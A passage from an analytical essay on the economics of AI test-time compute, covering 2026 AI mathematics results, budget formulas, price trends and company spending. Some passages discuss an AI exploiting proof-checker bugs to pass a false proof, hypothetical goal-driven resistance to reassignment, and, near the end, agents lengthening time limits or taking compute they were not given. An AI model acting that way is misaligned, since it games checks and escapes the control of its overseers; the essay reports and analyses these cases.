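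The definition needs a boundary, which Tillman calls N, the amount of compute per task such that tasks using N or less took up 99% of all training compute. If the largest task set the boundary instead, it could be a single outlier from which the model would have learned little. Tillman then describes extrapolation with two numbers.

The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier trend would predict. If f is the curve fitted to results below N, then p is the number that makes

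score at C = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

for a budget C larger than N. For example, let N be 100,000 tokens, and suppose that a model scores 50 there after gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase. The old trend predicts 60 at a million tokens. If the model actually scores 55, p is 0.5. If it stops improving at 2 million tokens, its ceiling is 20. A model without any extrapolation has a slope of zero.

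Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 were probably in that last position, and that developers began to master extrapolation only in the year before the essay, perhaps only in some fields. AISI had independently dated the change to about the same time. It wrote that until late 2025, many models stopped improving early in cyber tests because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors and planned badly over long stretches. Models released from November 2025 could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The two oldest of the six models also levelled off sooner on FrontierMath than most of the newer ones.

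All ten models in the capture-the-flag tests, including older ones such as o3 from April 2025, were still gaining at least one point per tenfold increase in token budget at 50 million tokens. These gains may come from weak extrapolation or from repetition. A long run with feedback lets a model try one idea after another, which helps even a model that has learned nothing about long tasks.

One result suggests that newer models build on their earlier work during a long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget, counting a success if any of the ten succeeded. If a long run were only a series of separate attempts, splitting it up should make little difference. On average the ten short runs did better, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, where they raised the score from 42% to 61%. But their advantage shrank with newer models on all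 five tests, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. The FrontierMath result could be partly luck because it is based on only 12 problems.

These results do not prove compute extrapolation in Tillman's sense, because the companies do not publish N. A model that keeps improving up to 50 million tokens may have trained on tasks of that size. Compaction also makes a long run more familiar to the model than the total token count suggests. The model never works from much more than 130,000 tokens at a time, and it has to learn to write a summary that lets it carry on. Tillman expects that better handling of long texts and the use of groups of agents working together will raise both the ceiling and the slope.

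Tillman also expects the ceiling to vary by field and to be higher in mathematics and cybersecurity, where partial progress is easy to recognise. Tillman believes that in many cases there may be no ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times N. The published curves stop far short of that range. If Tillman is right, a buyer with a hard enough problem of this kind could keep getting better results with budgets far larger than any used in the model's training.

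## The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs of 2026 as compute-hungry goals

In 2026, AI companies began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n such pairs, and a rescaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat the rescaled grid by much. The model showed that, for infinitely many n, some arrangements have at least n¹⁺ᵟ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

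OpenAI was testing a general reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's questions and had not aimed it at this problem in particular. Few people had looked for a counterexample, and this one required a long, difficult construction with no early sign that it would work. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who contributed to a companion paper on the result, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AIs "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

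OpenAI then gave its models different amounts of test-time compute on the same problem and charted how often they succeeded. o1's chart averaged over a whole exam, but a chart for one problem lets a buyer work out what a solution costs. If runs with budget C succeed a fraction s of the time, each success costs C/s on average. For example, hypothetical $100 runs that succeed 2% of the time would cost $5,000 per proof, while $1,000 runs that succeed 40% of the time would cost $2,500, so the longer runs would be cheaper. If the longer runs succeeded only 10% of the time, a proof would cost $10,000, and repeating the short runs would be cheaper.

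OpenAI could measure this only because a model had already solved the problem. For an unsolved problem, s is unknown and may be zero, so a company has to choose its budget without the chart.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

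On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of these problems. It had started training a new internal model a few days earlier and had already seen the model's mathematical ability jump. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company responded by assigning groups of agents to every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

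Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, showing in about 50 hours that breakdown can occur in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

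A group of about 10,000 agents proved on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can form a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and to verify it.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, and about 300 billion across all the problems. Divided evenly among 10,000 agents, the Navier–Stokes total comes to 13 million tokens each. The UK AI Security Institute has given single agents budgets of that order, although its budgets also count the tokens an agent reads. The effort was so large mainly because there were so many agents. It also went beyond ordinary parallel scaling, since the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and could use each other's results. One success doesn't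 show how many agents the problem needed.

OpenAI's written account gives no cost. On a call with reporters, its executives put the figure in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. Both sums exclude the tokens the agents read, and the internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called the work a "very expensive process" but added that such costs tend to fall. The prize money cannot have been the motive, because it was less than the cost and OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

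The rumour was about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, and that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this.

### Four thousand problems at once

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released the results of spreading compute over many goals. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Williams (2026) puts the number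 of results at 706 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* and reports that mathematicians now call the release "The Drop".

Trying many problems once can be a better use of compute than trying one problem many times, partly because each failure is evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a solver that does not know its own chances, that the probability of success per attempt is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in ten and one in a billion. The first attempt then has about a 0.54% chance of working, but after 100 failures the next attempt has only about a 0.06% chance. An attempt on a fresh problem of the same kind is more than eight times as likely to succeed, so the solver should stay with the old problem only if its solution is worth more than eight times as much.

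Minsky's machine can't make this switch because it values no other problem. A company with thousands of problems to choose from gives up work on others it values whenever it uses compute on one. This limits how much compute it will use on any single problem, even if the total is huge.

Easy problems can also be very cheap. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten results at roughly $2,000 at public prices, or about $200 each. On Willison's pricing, the Navier–Stokes proof cost more than 30,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the $2,000 may not include failed attempts at other problems.

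### A failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are separate copies of the model working on assigned tasks. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's agents later wrote about 4,000 times as many on Navier–Stokes.

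Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis but did not prove the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places all of them, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. Only two of the 60 subagents developed the main ideas. Thirty tried to find new ideas and failed, and most of the others made smaller contributions or checked the work.

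Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* includes an account of the second session that Claude wrote from the logs, with no human editing. In that account, Sumner keeps asking for more. The coordinating copy of Claude began by reading 106 ideas left over from an earlier session of about 1,000 agents and concluded that none amounted to a partial proof. It told Sumner that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". After it showed that half the zeros lie on the critical line, Sumner asked it to push on to two thirds. At the end, it recommended that a person read the paper next.

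The model still had some control over its use of compute. Sumner set the general direction, but the coordinator decided how many subagents to launch and what each should do, and some subagents launched helpers. Minsky's machine goes further and acquires computers nobody has given it, whereas Claude was dividing up computing time on a system Anthropic had provided.

### The proof of November

Anthropic did not expect the August techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the August result, announced a proof found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a wider family of functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alpöge's timeline, which starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October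 and ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with the general proof.

The work started from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same zero, which one can study by differentiating. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart, because nobody knows how to differentiate them. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified case and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. By Alpöge's account, Claude then "far outpaced" its human partner. It proposed a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates some multiplicity. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, the chain has length √X, so a sum up to a million needs a chain of about a thousand.

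Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version proves exactly the same five theorems and passed all its checks the next day. More than 99% of the original text was therefore unnecessary, though writing it may have been the quickest way to a first proof.

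No figure for the compute behind the proof was public by early December. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge did not say how much of Anthropic's computing power the work used. The claim in that title is plausible but rests on no measurement. The length of the code gives only a very rough idea of the compute used. If a line takes ten tokens, writing 17 million lines once takes 170 million tokens, over five times the output of the August attempt. But scripts could have generated some of those lines with much less compute, and this estimate leaves out the search for the proof.

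Forecasts were also a poor guide to what the proof would take. Forecasters on Metaculus expected it in the 2040s as recently as July, and still expected it in 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz also shows a conversation in which Claude estimated a 0.05% chance that such an effort would succeed within 40 days.

### Who was in charge of the compute

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, so for a few days in September some of OpenAI's agents had exactly the goal in Minsky's story. They did not reach it, and OpenAI moved them to Navier–Stokes because it expected more from that problem. An agent that cared only about the Riemann hypothesis would have had a reason to resist the move, but OpenAI did not report any resistance. The lack of reported resistance is only weak evidence about what such agents would do with more freedom, since OpenAI was monitoring and isolating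 them.

At both companies, people chose the problems and supplied the computers. OpenAI's staff set and revised the budget as new results came in. The company already controlled the compute, so the main drawback of using it for mathematics was that other work had to wait.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, nevertheless saw the proof as a serious warning. He argued that the methods behind it should work for anything one can definitely test, including the design of better AI. Williams, who also recalls Bostrom's version of the story, thinks this kind of ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. They disagree about how capable the models are. The machine in the story is dangerous because it cares only about its answer and can seize what it needs, and a correct proof is not evidence of either trait.

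### Formal proof as a stopping condition

Bostrom argues that, because some doubt would remain, a machine with a proof would keep using compute to check it. People did something similar after Alpöge's announcement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists checks that finished within hours. By the next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library had declared full confidence in the proof. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), explains how they ruled out several kinds of mistake.

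The code could have proved something other than the Riemann hypothesis, but two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Lean's library. The proof could also have relied on a hidden assumption, but Sutherland and Rubinstein both found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. Because malicious code in the files could have interfered with the checking, the testers used an exported copy that could not run anything.

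The checking software itself could still be wrong. On the day of the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled past bugs in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, that had made it possible to prove 0 = 1 (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Aaronson wrote that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws to prove something false. Aaronson still bet on the proof, partly because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. The testers dealt with the risk by running several independently written checkers. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

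Extra checkers help only against mistakes they do not share. Suppose each checker has a 0.1% chance of accepting a particular false proof because of its own bugs, and there is a 0.001% chance of a flaw common to all of them. One checker then accepts the false proof about 0.1% of the time, two both accept it about 0.0011% of the time, and three all accept it about 0.0010% of the time. The third checker adds almost nothing, and a hundred more would add even less. To reduce the remaining doubt, someone has to find a different kind of check.

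In the earlier formula, one more check is worth εδ, where ε is the chance of an unnoticed failure and δ is the chance that another check would catch it. Formal checking makes ε very small, and δ is also small after a few independent checkers have run. Neither reaches zero, so an agent with free compute would keep checking, while anyone paying for compute would soon stop. One independent checker went through all 17 million lines in less than 28 minutes, so checking the proof took very little compute compared with finding it.

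The doubters were also separate from the solver. Sutherland at MIT, Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo and many others repeated the checks on their own computers, and each could decide when to stop. Bostrom's machine has to rely on its own memory and checking. It could stop much more easily if its goal were to satisfy an outside checker, but exploiting a bug in the checker might then be easier than proving the theorem. If the machine did that, its run would end with a false proof.

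A formal check can also end a search only if the search succeeds. It had no bearing on the August attempt, which ended with a different theorem, or on the Millennium problems that OpenAI's agents left unsolved. In those cases people had to decide that further effort was not worth the compute. Minsky's machine would do most of its damage while it still had no proof, and a perfect checker would not prevent that damage.

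Some goals have no such check. The Clay Institute holds that formal verification alone is not enough for its prize, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The proof must also gain broad acceptance, and mathematicians must understand it, which no program can certify. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein used three companies' models to help write a 265-page draft guide to the argument. The draft still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it leaves unproved, so much work remains, and some of it will take more compute.

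### Rivalry and the next problem

Minsky's machine needs computers because its problem is hard, but OpenAI also had a competitive reason to spend millions of dollars that week. It acted on a mistaken rumour about a rival. Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. The rumour helps explain why OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems at once, with a model still in training, though it might have tried them soon anyway because it had a much stronger model to test.

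Each company kept working after the other succeeded. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's. The Riemann proof built on a line of work that, according to Alpöge's timeline, began with an OpenAI result. Each company's published successes gave the other new ideas and a reason to compete, both of which make further spending more attractive.

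Finding an answer can make it more valuable for a company to compute something else, whereas the machine in the story loses its main reason to compute. The Euler solution made Navier–Stokes look easier, and OpenAI went from nearly 100 agents on Euler to about 10,000 on Navier–Stokes. By the time Mowshowitz wrote about the Riemann proof, five days after its announcement, attention had moved to another Millennium problem, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Prediction markets put the chance of an answer before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5% the week before.

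## How much compute it pays companies and users to buy

Rivalry can explain why a company starts an expensive run, but the company still has to decide how large to make it. The usual rule is to stop when one more dollar of compute would bring in less than a dollar's worth of results. If returns are log-linear, meaning each doubling of compute adds the same value, a buyer following this rule will use more compute when its price falls but spend the same amount on each task. AI companies' spending has nevertheless grown very quickly, so log-linear returns can be only part of the reason.

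### The best budget on a logarithmic curve

Suppose that a solution is worth V dollars, that a unit of compute costs p dollars, and that C units give a success probability of

P(C) = a + b ln C

where ln is the natural logarithm. The buyer's expected profit is

V(a + b ln C) − pC

One more unit of compute adds bV/C to the expected value and costs p. The two are equal when

C = bV/p

and spending, pC, is then bV. The price has dropped out. If it halves, the buyer uses twice as much compute for the same money, and the chance of success rises by b ln 2. A better model that needs half as many tokens for every score has the same effect.

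The constant b is therefore the share of a task's value that is worth spending on compute. On ARC-AGI, o3 gained 11.8 points from 172 times as much compute, which gives

b = 0.118 / ln 172 ≈ 0.023

A buyer facing that curve should spend about 2.3% of what a solution is worth. The smaller budget of $26 per puzzle is therefore right if a solution is worth about $1,100, and the larger budget of $4,560 only if it is worth about $199,000.

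That is five times the average cost of each extra solved puzzle in o3's largest run, which was $38,400. The average covers the whole increase in spending, including the early dollars, which raised the score the most. Someone who valued a solution at $38,400 would roughly break even by moving from the smaller budget to the larger one. They would do better to stop at about $880, which would bring two thirds of the gain in score for a fifth of the money.

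The slopes from earlier tests give very different shares:

| Test | Points per tenfold increase in compute | Share of a task's value worth spending |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, o1 thinking for longer | about 30 | 13% |
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 6 | 2.6% |
| ARC-AGI, o3 | 5.3 | 2.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | about 1 | 0.4% |
| HealthBench | about 0.1 | 0.04% |

Each share applies only to the range of budgets over which the testers measured the slope. The first few thousand tokens on a HealthBench question may be well worth buying, even though almost none of the tokens after the first 16,000 are.

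The formula also applies only if the buyer commits the money in advance. A buyer with a reliable checker can pay as they go and stop at the first correct solution. It is then worth spending up to bV/(1 − P) on a task that is still unsolved, because all the remaining gains come from unsolved tasks. When 87.5% of tasks are already solved, this limit is eight times bV. The average bill in this example is only about 18% higher, since most tasks are solved long before they reach the limit.

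### What a solution is worth

In a July 2026 note, METR compares ways of measuring an agent whose score depends on spending. It plots score against spending for the agent and for people. On most current tasks, the agent does better on a small budget, but its curve flattens sooner, so people do better on a large one. A buyer who can use both should pay for the agent until the next dollar would buy more progress from a person.

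What a person would charge for the same work also limits V. If a person will solve an ARC-AGI puzzle for $5, a solution from o3 is worth at most $5 to a buyer, however hard the puzzle is for the model. The formula then gives a budget of 11 cents, but a single attempt by o3 cost about $4.50, so the buyer should have hired the person. Nobody was offering a proof of breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations at any price, so OpenAI had no such limit on what it might reasonably pay.

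The curve is hard to measure. METR points out that spending should include everything the work requires, such as the cost of running experiments. An agent that knows it has a week may also plan differently from one that has a day, so its score after the first day may differ from what it would have scored if given only one day.

### When cheaper compute leads to a bigger bill

Spending stays constant only if returns are logarithmic and the value of a solution is fixed. METR describes another common pattern, a power law, in which the score is proportional to Cᵅ for some α between 0 and 1. The best budget is then a share α of the value obtained. Cheaper compute raises the value obtained, so it also raises the bill. If the price falls by a factor f, spending grows by a factor of

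f^(α/(1−α))

A 13-fold fall in price multiplies spending by about 2.4 if α is 0.25 and by 13 if α is 0.5. A power law cannot keep describing a probability as compute increases, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but it may describe results without an obvious ceiling, such as a program's speed.

The value of a solution can also rise steeply as reliability nears 100%. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% may be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. In a job with 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job 0.6% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 37% of the time. If reliability per step follows o3's slope, then at around 95% the returns increase with compute for any job of more than about 42 steps. A buyer in that position should either spend enough to make the model very reliable or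 not attempt the job.

Lower prices also make more tasks worth attempting. Suppose a firm has 400 jobs worth more than $100 each, 10 of which are worth more than $1,000. If an agent costs $1,000 per job, the firm uses it on 10 jobs and pays $10,000. If the cost falls to $100, the firm uses it on all 400 and pays $40,000, four times as much.

Spending can also fall. Once a model has reached its highest possible score, more compute can't raise it, so a lower price makes the same result cheaper. This has happened with the original ARC-AGI puzzles.

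When compute is free, the formula has no finite answer. Use then stops only when the score stops rising or something outside the buyer's calculation limits it. Minsky's machine is in this position. To a lesser extent, so is a user with a flat monthly subscription, who pays nothing extra for another long answer and only has to wait for it. Companies protect themselves with usage limits. In May 2026, Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that developers saw these limits, and the blocking of some outside tools, as signs of a compute shortage.

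### Falling prices and rising frontier costs

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

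The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, by 66% per quarter when the score first becomes possible and by 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new level of ability before competitors catch up. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr points out that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in price. Another commenter expects the cost of finished work to fall more slowly, because it also includes retries, checking and human approval.

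Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about threefold per year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from ninefold to 900-fold per year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimate is lower partly because they priced whole benchmarks instead of single tokens, and newer models use more tokens per question.

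Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of compute falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much compute, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came with higher spending. Among the models with the best scores for their cost, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast with cost held constant. The effect was much smaller on AIME and on a test of software repairs. The GPQA Diamond result also depends on which models are included. Holding cost constant made no difference among the seven models that set new records, though seven are too few to settle the question.

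Under the formula, people should not spend more per task just because compute gets cheaper or a model needs fewer tokens. Spending per task should rise only if the curve gets steeper, the task becomes more valuable, or one of the exceptions applies. METR sees some evidence that the curve has changed, because newer models seem to reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. A larger budget then becomes worth paying because the extra spending now improves results.

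Ord's concern about these recurring bills extends to the big AI companies that run the models. They were already starting to use more compute to serve customers than to train models, so answers that cost 10 or 100 times as much would directly affect their profits. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepts much of this but thinks Ord underestimates how quickly costs fall. If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

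Denain is right about people who can wait, and Ord's point applies to people who want the best result now. At o3's slope of 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 13-fold annual fall in cost lets a buyer gain about 5.9 points per year without spending more. Increasing the budget three- to 18-fold per year would add another 2.5 to 6.7 points. Budget growth can add about as much as falling costs, but it runs out much sooner, because three years of tenfold increases would turn a $100 budget into $100,000.

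### Buying without knowing the price or the benefit

A buyer needs to know both p and b to use the formula, and most know neither. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a "credence good", an economist's term for something whose value the buyer can't judge even after buying it, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary. If a model solves a task at high effort, the user can't tell whether low effort would have been enough, and running the task again to find out usually costs more than the information is worth.

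The listed price per token is a poor guide to what users pay. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites measurements by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower listed price cost more to use in about a third of 336 comparisons. Models write different amounts of hidden reasoning, and the same question can cost quite different amounts on repeated calls. *The Price of Thinking* also reports that explicitly setting Claude Sonnet 5 to high effort cost about a cent more per call than omitting the setting, although high effort was the documented default.

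Small differences in cost multiply when a model works as an agent. On the software repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol completed at every effort setting, raising the effort increased the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Sol thought for longer at each step and made more calls, an average of 28.4 instead of 14.7. With more calls, it also spent more on rereading its earlier work, which raised the cost of reading from $0.17 to $0.60.

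Turning reasoning off can cost even more. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, low-effort reasoning before each action reduced the average number of calls from 21.5 to 5.4. Running the model without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably choose the right effort from a description of the task, so a buyer can't leave the choice to the model. They also want companies to make reasoning charges verifiable.

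### A case where extra reasoning did not pay

Stock trading should be a good market for extra reasoning, because a slightly better decision can earn far more than the tokens cost. *The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model ranked 100 large US stocks by their expected performance over the next five days. A simulated portfolio bought the top ten and bet against the bottom ten. Chen and Wang changed only the reasoning effort.

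They repeated the test with three kinds of information: numerical data, news that named the companies, and news with the names removed. None of the nine comparisons between low effort and the models' lowest setting, which for two of the models was no reasoning, showed a reliable gain after trading costs. The largest estimate was an extra 6.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per day, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 7.2 to a gain of 19.6. Intervals this wide don't rule out a valuable benefit or a serious loss.

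Chen and Wang also ran each comparison three times on 48 of the days. With unnamed news, low effort reduced DeepSeek's return by 9.0 basis points per day, and all three runs showed a loss. This is the study's clearest evidence of harm, but it is not strong. The three runs covered the same market days, so they are not independent, and the estimate for the same comparison over the full year was slightly positive. Even if extra reasoning had no effect and the nine repeated comparisons were independent, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one would look harmful at this standard.

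The obstacle was that b was too small to detect, or perhaps negative, not that compute was expensive. The whole study cost $415 in model fees, and low effort with the numerical data added less than 40 cents to GPT's bill for the year. Chen and Wang set the smallest gain worth having at 0.25 basis points per day, which is $25 per day on a portfolio of $1 million. Even a tiny improvement would therefore have covered the cost of the tokens many times over.

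More reasoning did not reliably help DeepSeek at higher settings either. With named news on the repeated days, DeepSeek did better at maximum effort than at high effort, but no better than without reasoning. The GPT results are weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because GPT used only about 90 reasoning tokens per set of 25 stocks at low effort. The models were also small and cheap, and 13 of the 18 portfolios in the main comparison lost money on average. Longer reasoning may not help a model that has little ability to predict returns.

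Trading lacks the quick feedback that makes compute useful in programming and formal proof. The result of a trade arrives days later and is mostly noise, so the model cannot use it to correct its reasoning. Chen and Wang recommend the lowest reasoning setting until tests on the actual task show a repeatable gain.

### Why AI companies are buying so much

AI companies are the largest buyers of compute. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic blamed its operating loss for the quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

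The formula gives a rough idea of how much of the $895 billion test-time scaling could justify. If customers eventually covered that sum by buying improvements at o3's slope, they would be spending 2.3% of the value of their tasks, so those tasks would have to be worth about $39 trillion, which is hard to believe of one company's customers. At the steeper slope of o1's AIME chart, the figure would be about $7 trillion. Anthropic's plans make more sense if most of the compute goes to training or to tasks where the returns are much better than in o3's largest run.

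The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The capacity to run agents has grown faster. It rose 4.6-fold in one year while computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's own computing power grew about fourfold per year in 2024 and 2025.

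Executives mostly attribute the buying to customer demand. The investor Tunguz has collected some of their remarks. In February 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "We've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models. A month later, Oracle's Safra Catz described turning customers away or making them wait. In February 2026, Alphabet's Sundar Pichai said that capacity was the company's main worry and spoke of "extraordinary demand". Executives have an interest in making demand sound strong, but Sevilla (2026) also found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

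Demand for tokens is the number of users times the number of tasks per user times the number of tokens per task. If demand grows fivefold in a year, the number of users and the number of tasks per user might each have doubled while tokens per task rose by a quarter. Or the first two might have stayed the same while tokens per task grew fivefold. Only growth in tokens per task can reflect test-time scaling, and even that may come from longer tasks. The published totals do not separate these cases.

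A person who used to ask a chatbot ten questions a day can now keep several agents working all day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. The researchers presumably don't pay for the tokens, so they are close to the case where tokens are free and the employer's allocation limits use.

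Training is a separate source of demand for compute, but reasoning models have made it more like serving customers, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, and in 2025 Epoch AI concluded that this almost certainly referred to reasoning training. Epoch AI expected this growth to slow to the general rate for training compute, about fourfold per year, once reasoning training used about as much compute as the rest of training.

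Test-time scaling explains how much companies spend on compute better than it explains why that spending keeps growing. The move to reasoning models made each answer many times longer, which caused a large one-off increase in spending. After that, log-linear returns alone would have kept spending per task constant as compute prices fell. Continued growth has to come from more tasks, more valuable tasks, models that make good use of larger budgets, or training.

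The same reasoning applies to whether the companies can earn their money back. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could do as many hours of work as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees if they ran today's best models. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold per year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Yet selling even a fifth of the new capacity at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Li and Bye warn that demand may not grow fast enough.

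That calculation assumes current prices, which may not hold. If customers' returns are log-linear and they have no new tasks to give the agents, extra capacity will not increase their total spending. Prices will fall until customers use the additional compute on their existing tasks, which will improve the results slightly. To earn trillions from the new data centres, the companies need customers to find much more work worth paying an agent to do.

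## AI agents that took computing resources they had not been given

Agents that are given more work often need permission to run programs, and sometimes to rent servers, which can let them use more compute than anyone intended. In a handful of reported cases, agents lengthened a time limit, diverted chips from their intended use or worked from machines that belonged to someone else. The models in these accounts did not use the extra compute to think for longer, as Minsky's machine would. One agent, however, tried to get more computing time because its task was running out of it.

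### Two hours, changed to four

The AI Scientist was an agent for automating machine-learning research. The Japanese company Sakana AI and researchers at two universities presented it in *The AI Scientist* (August 2024). It used language models to think of an idea, write code to test it, run the experiments and write a paper about the results. Its developers limited each run of the code to two hours.

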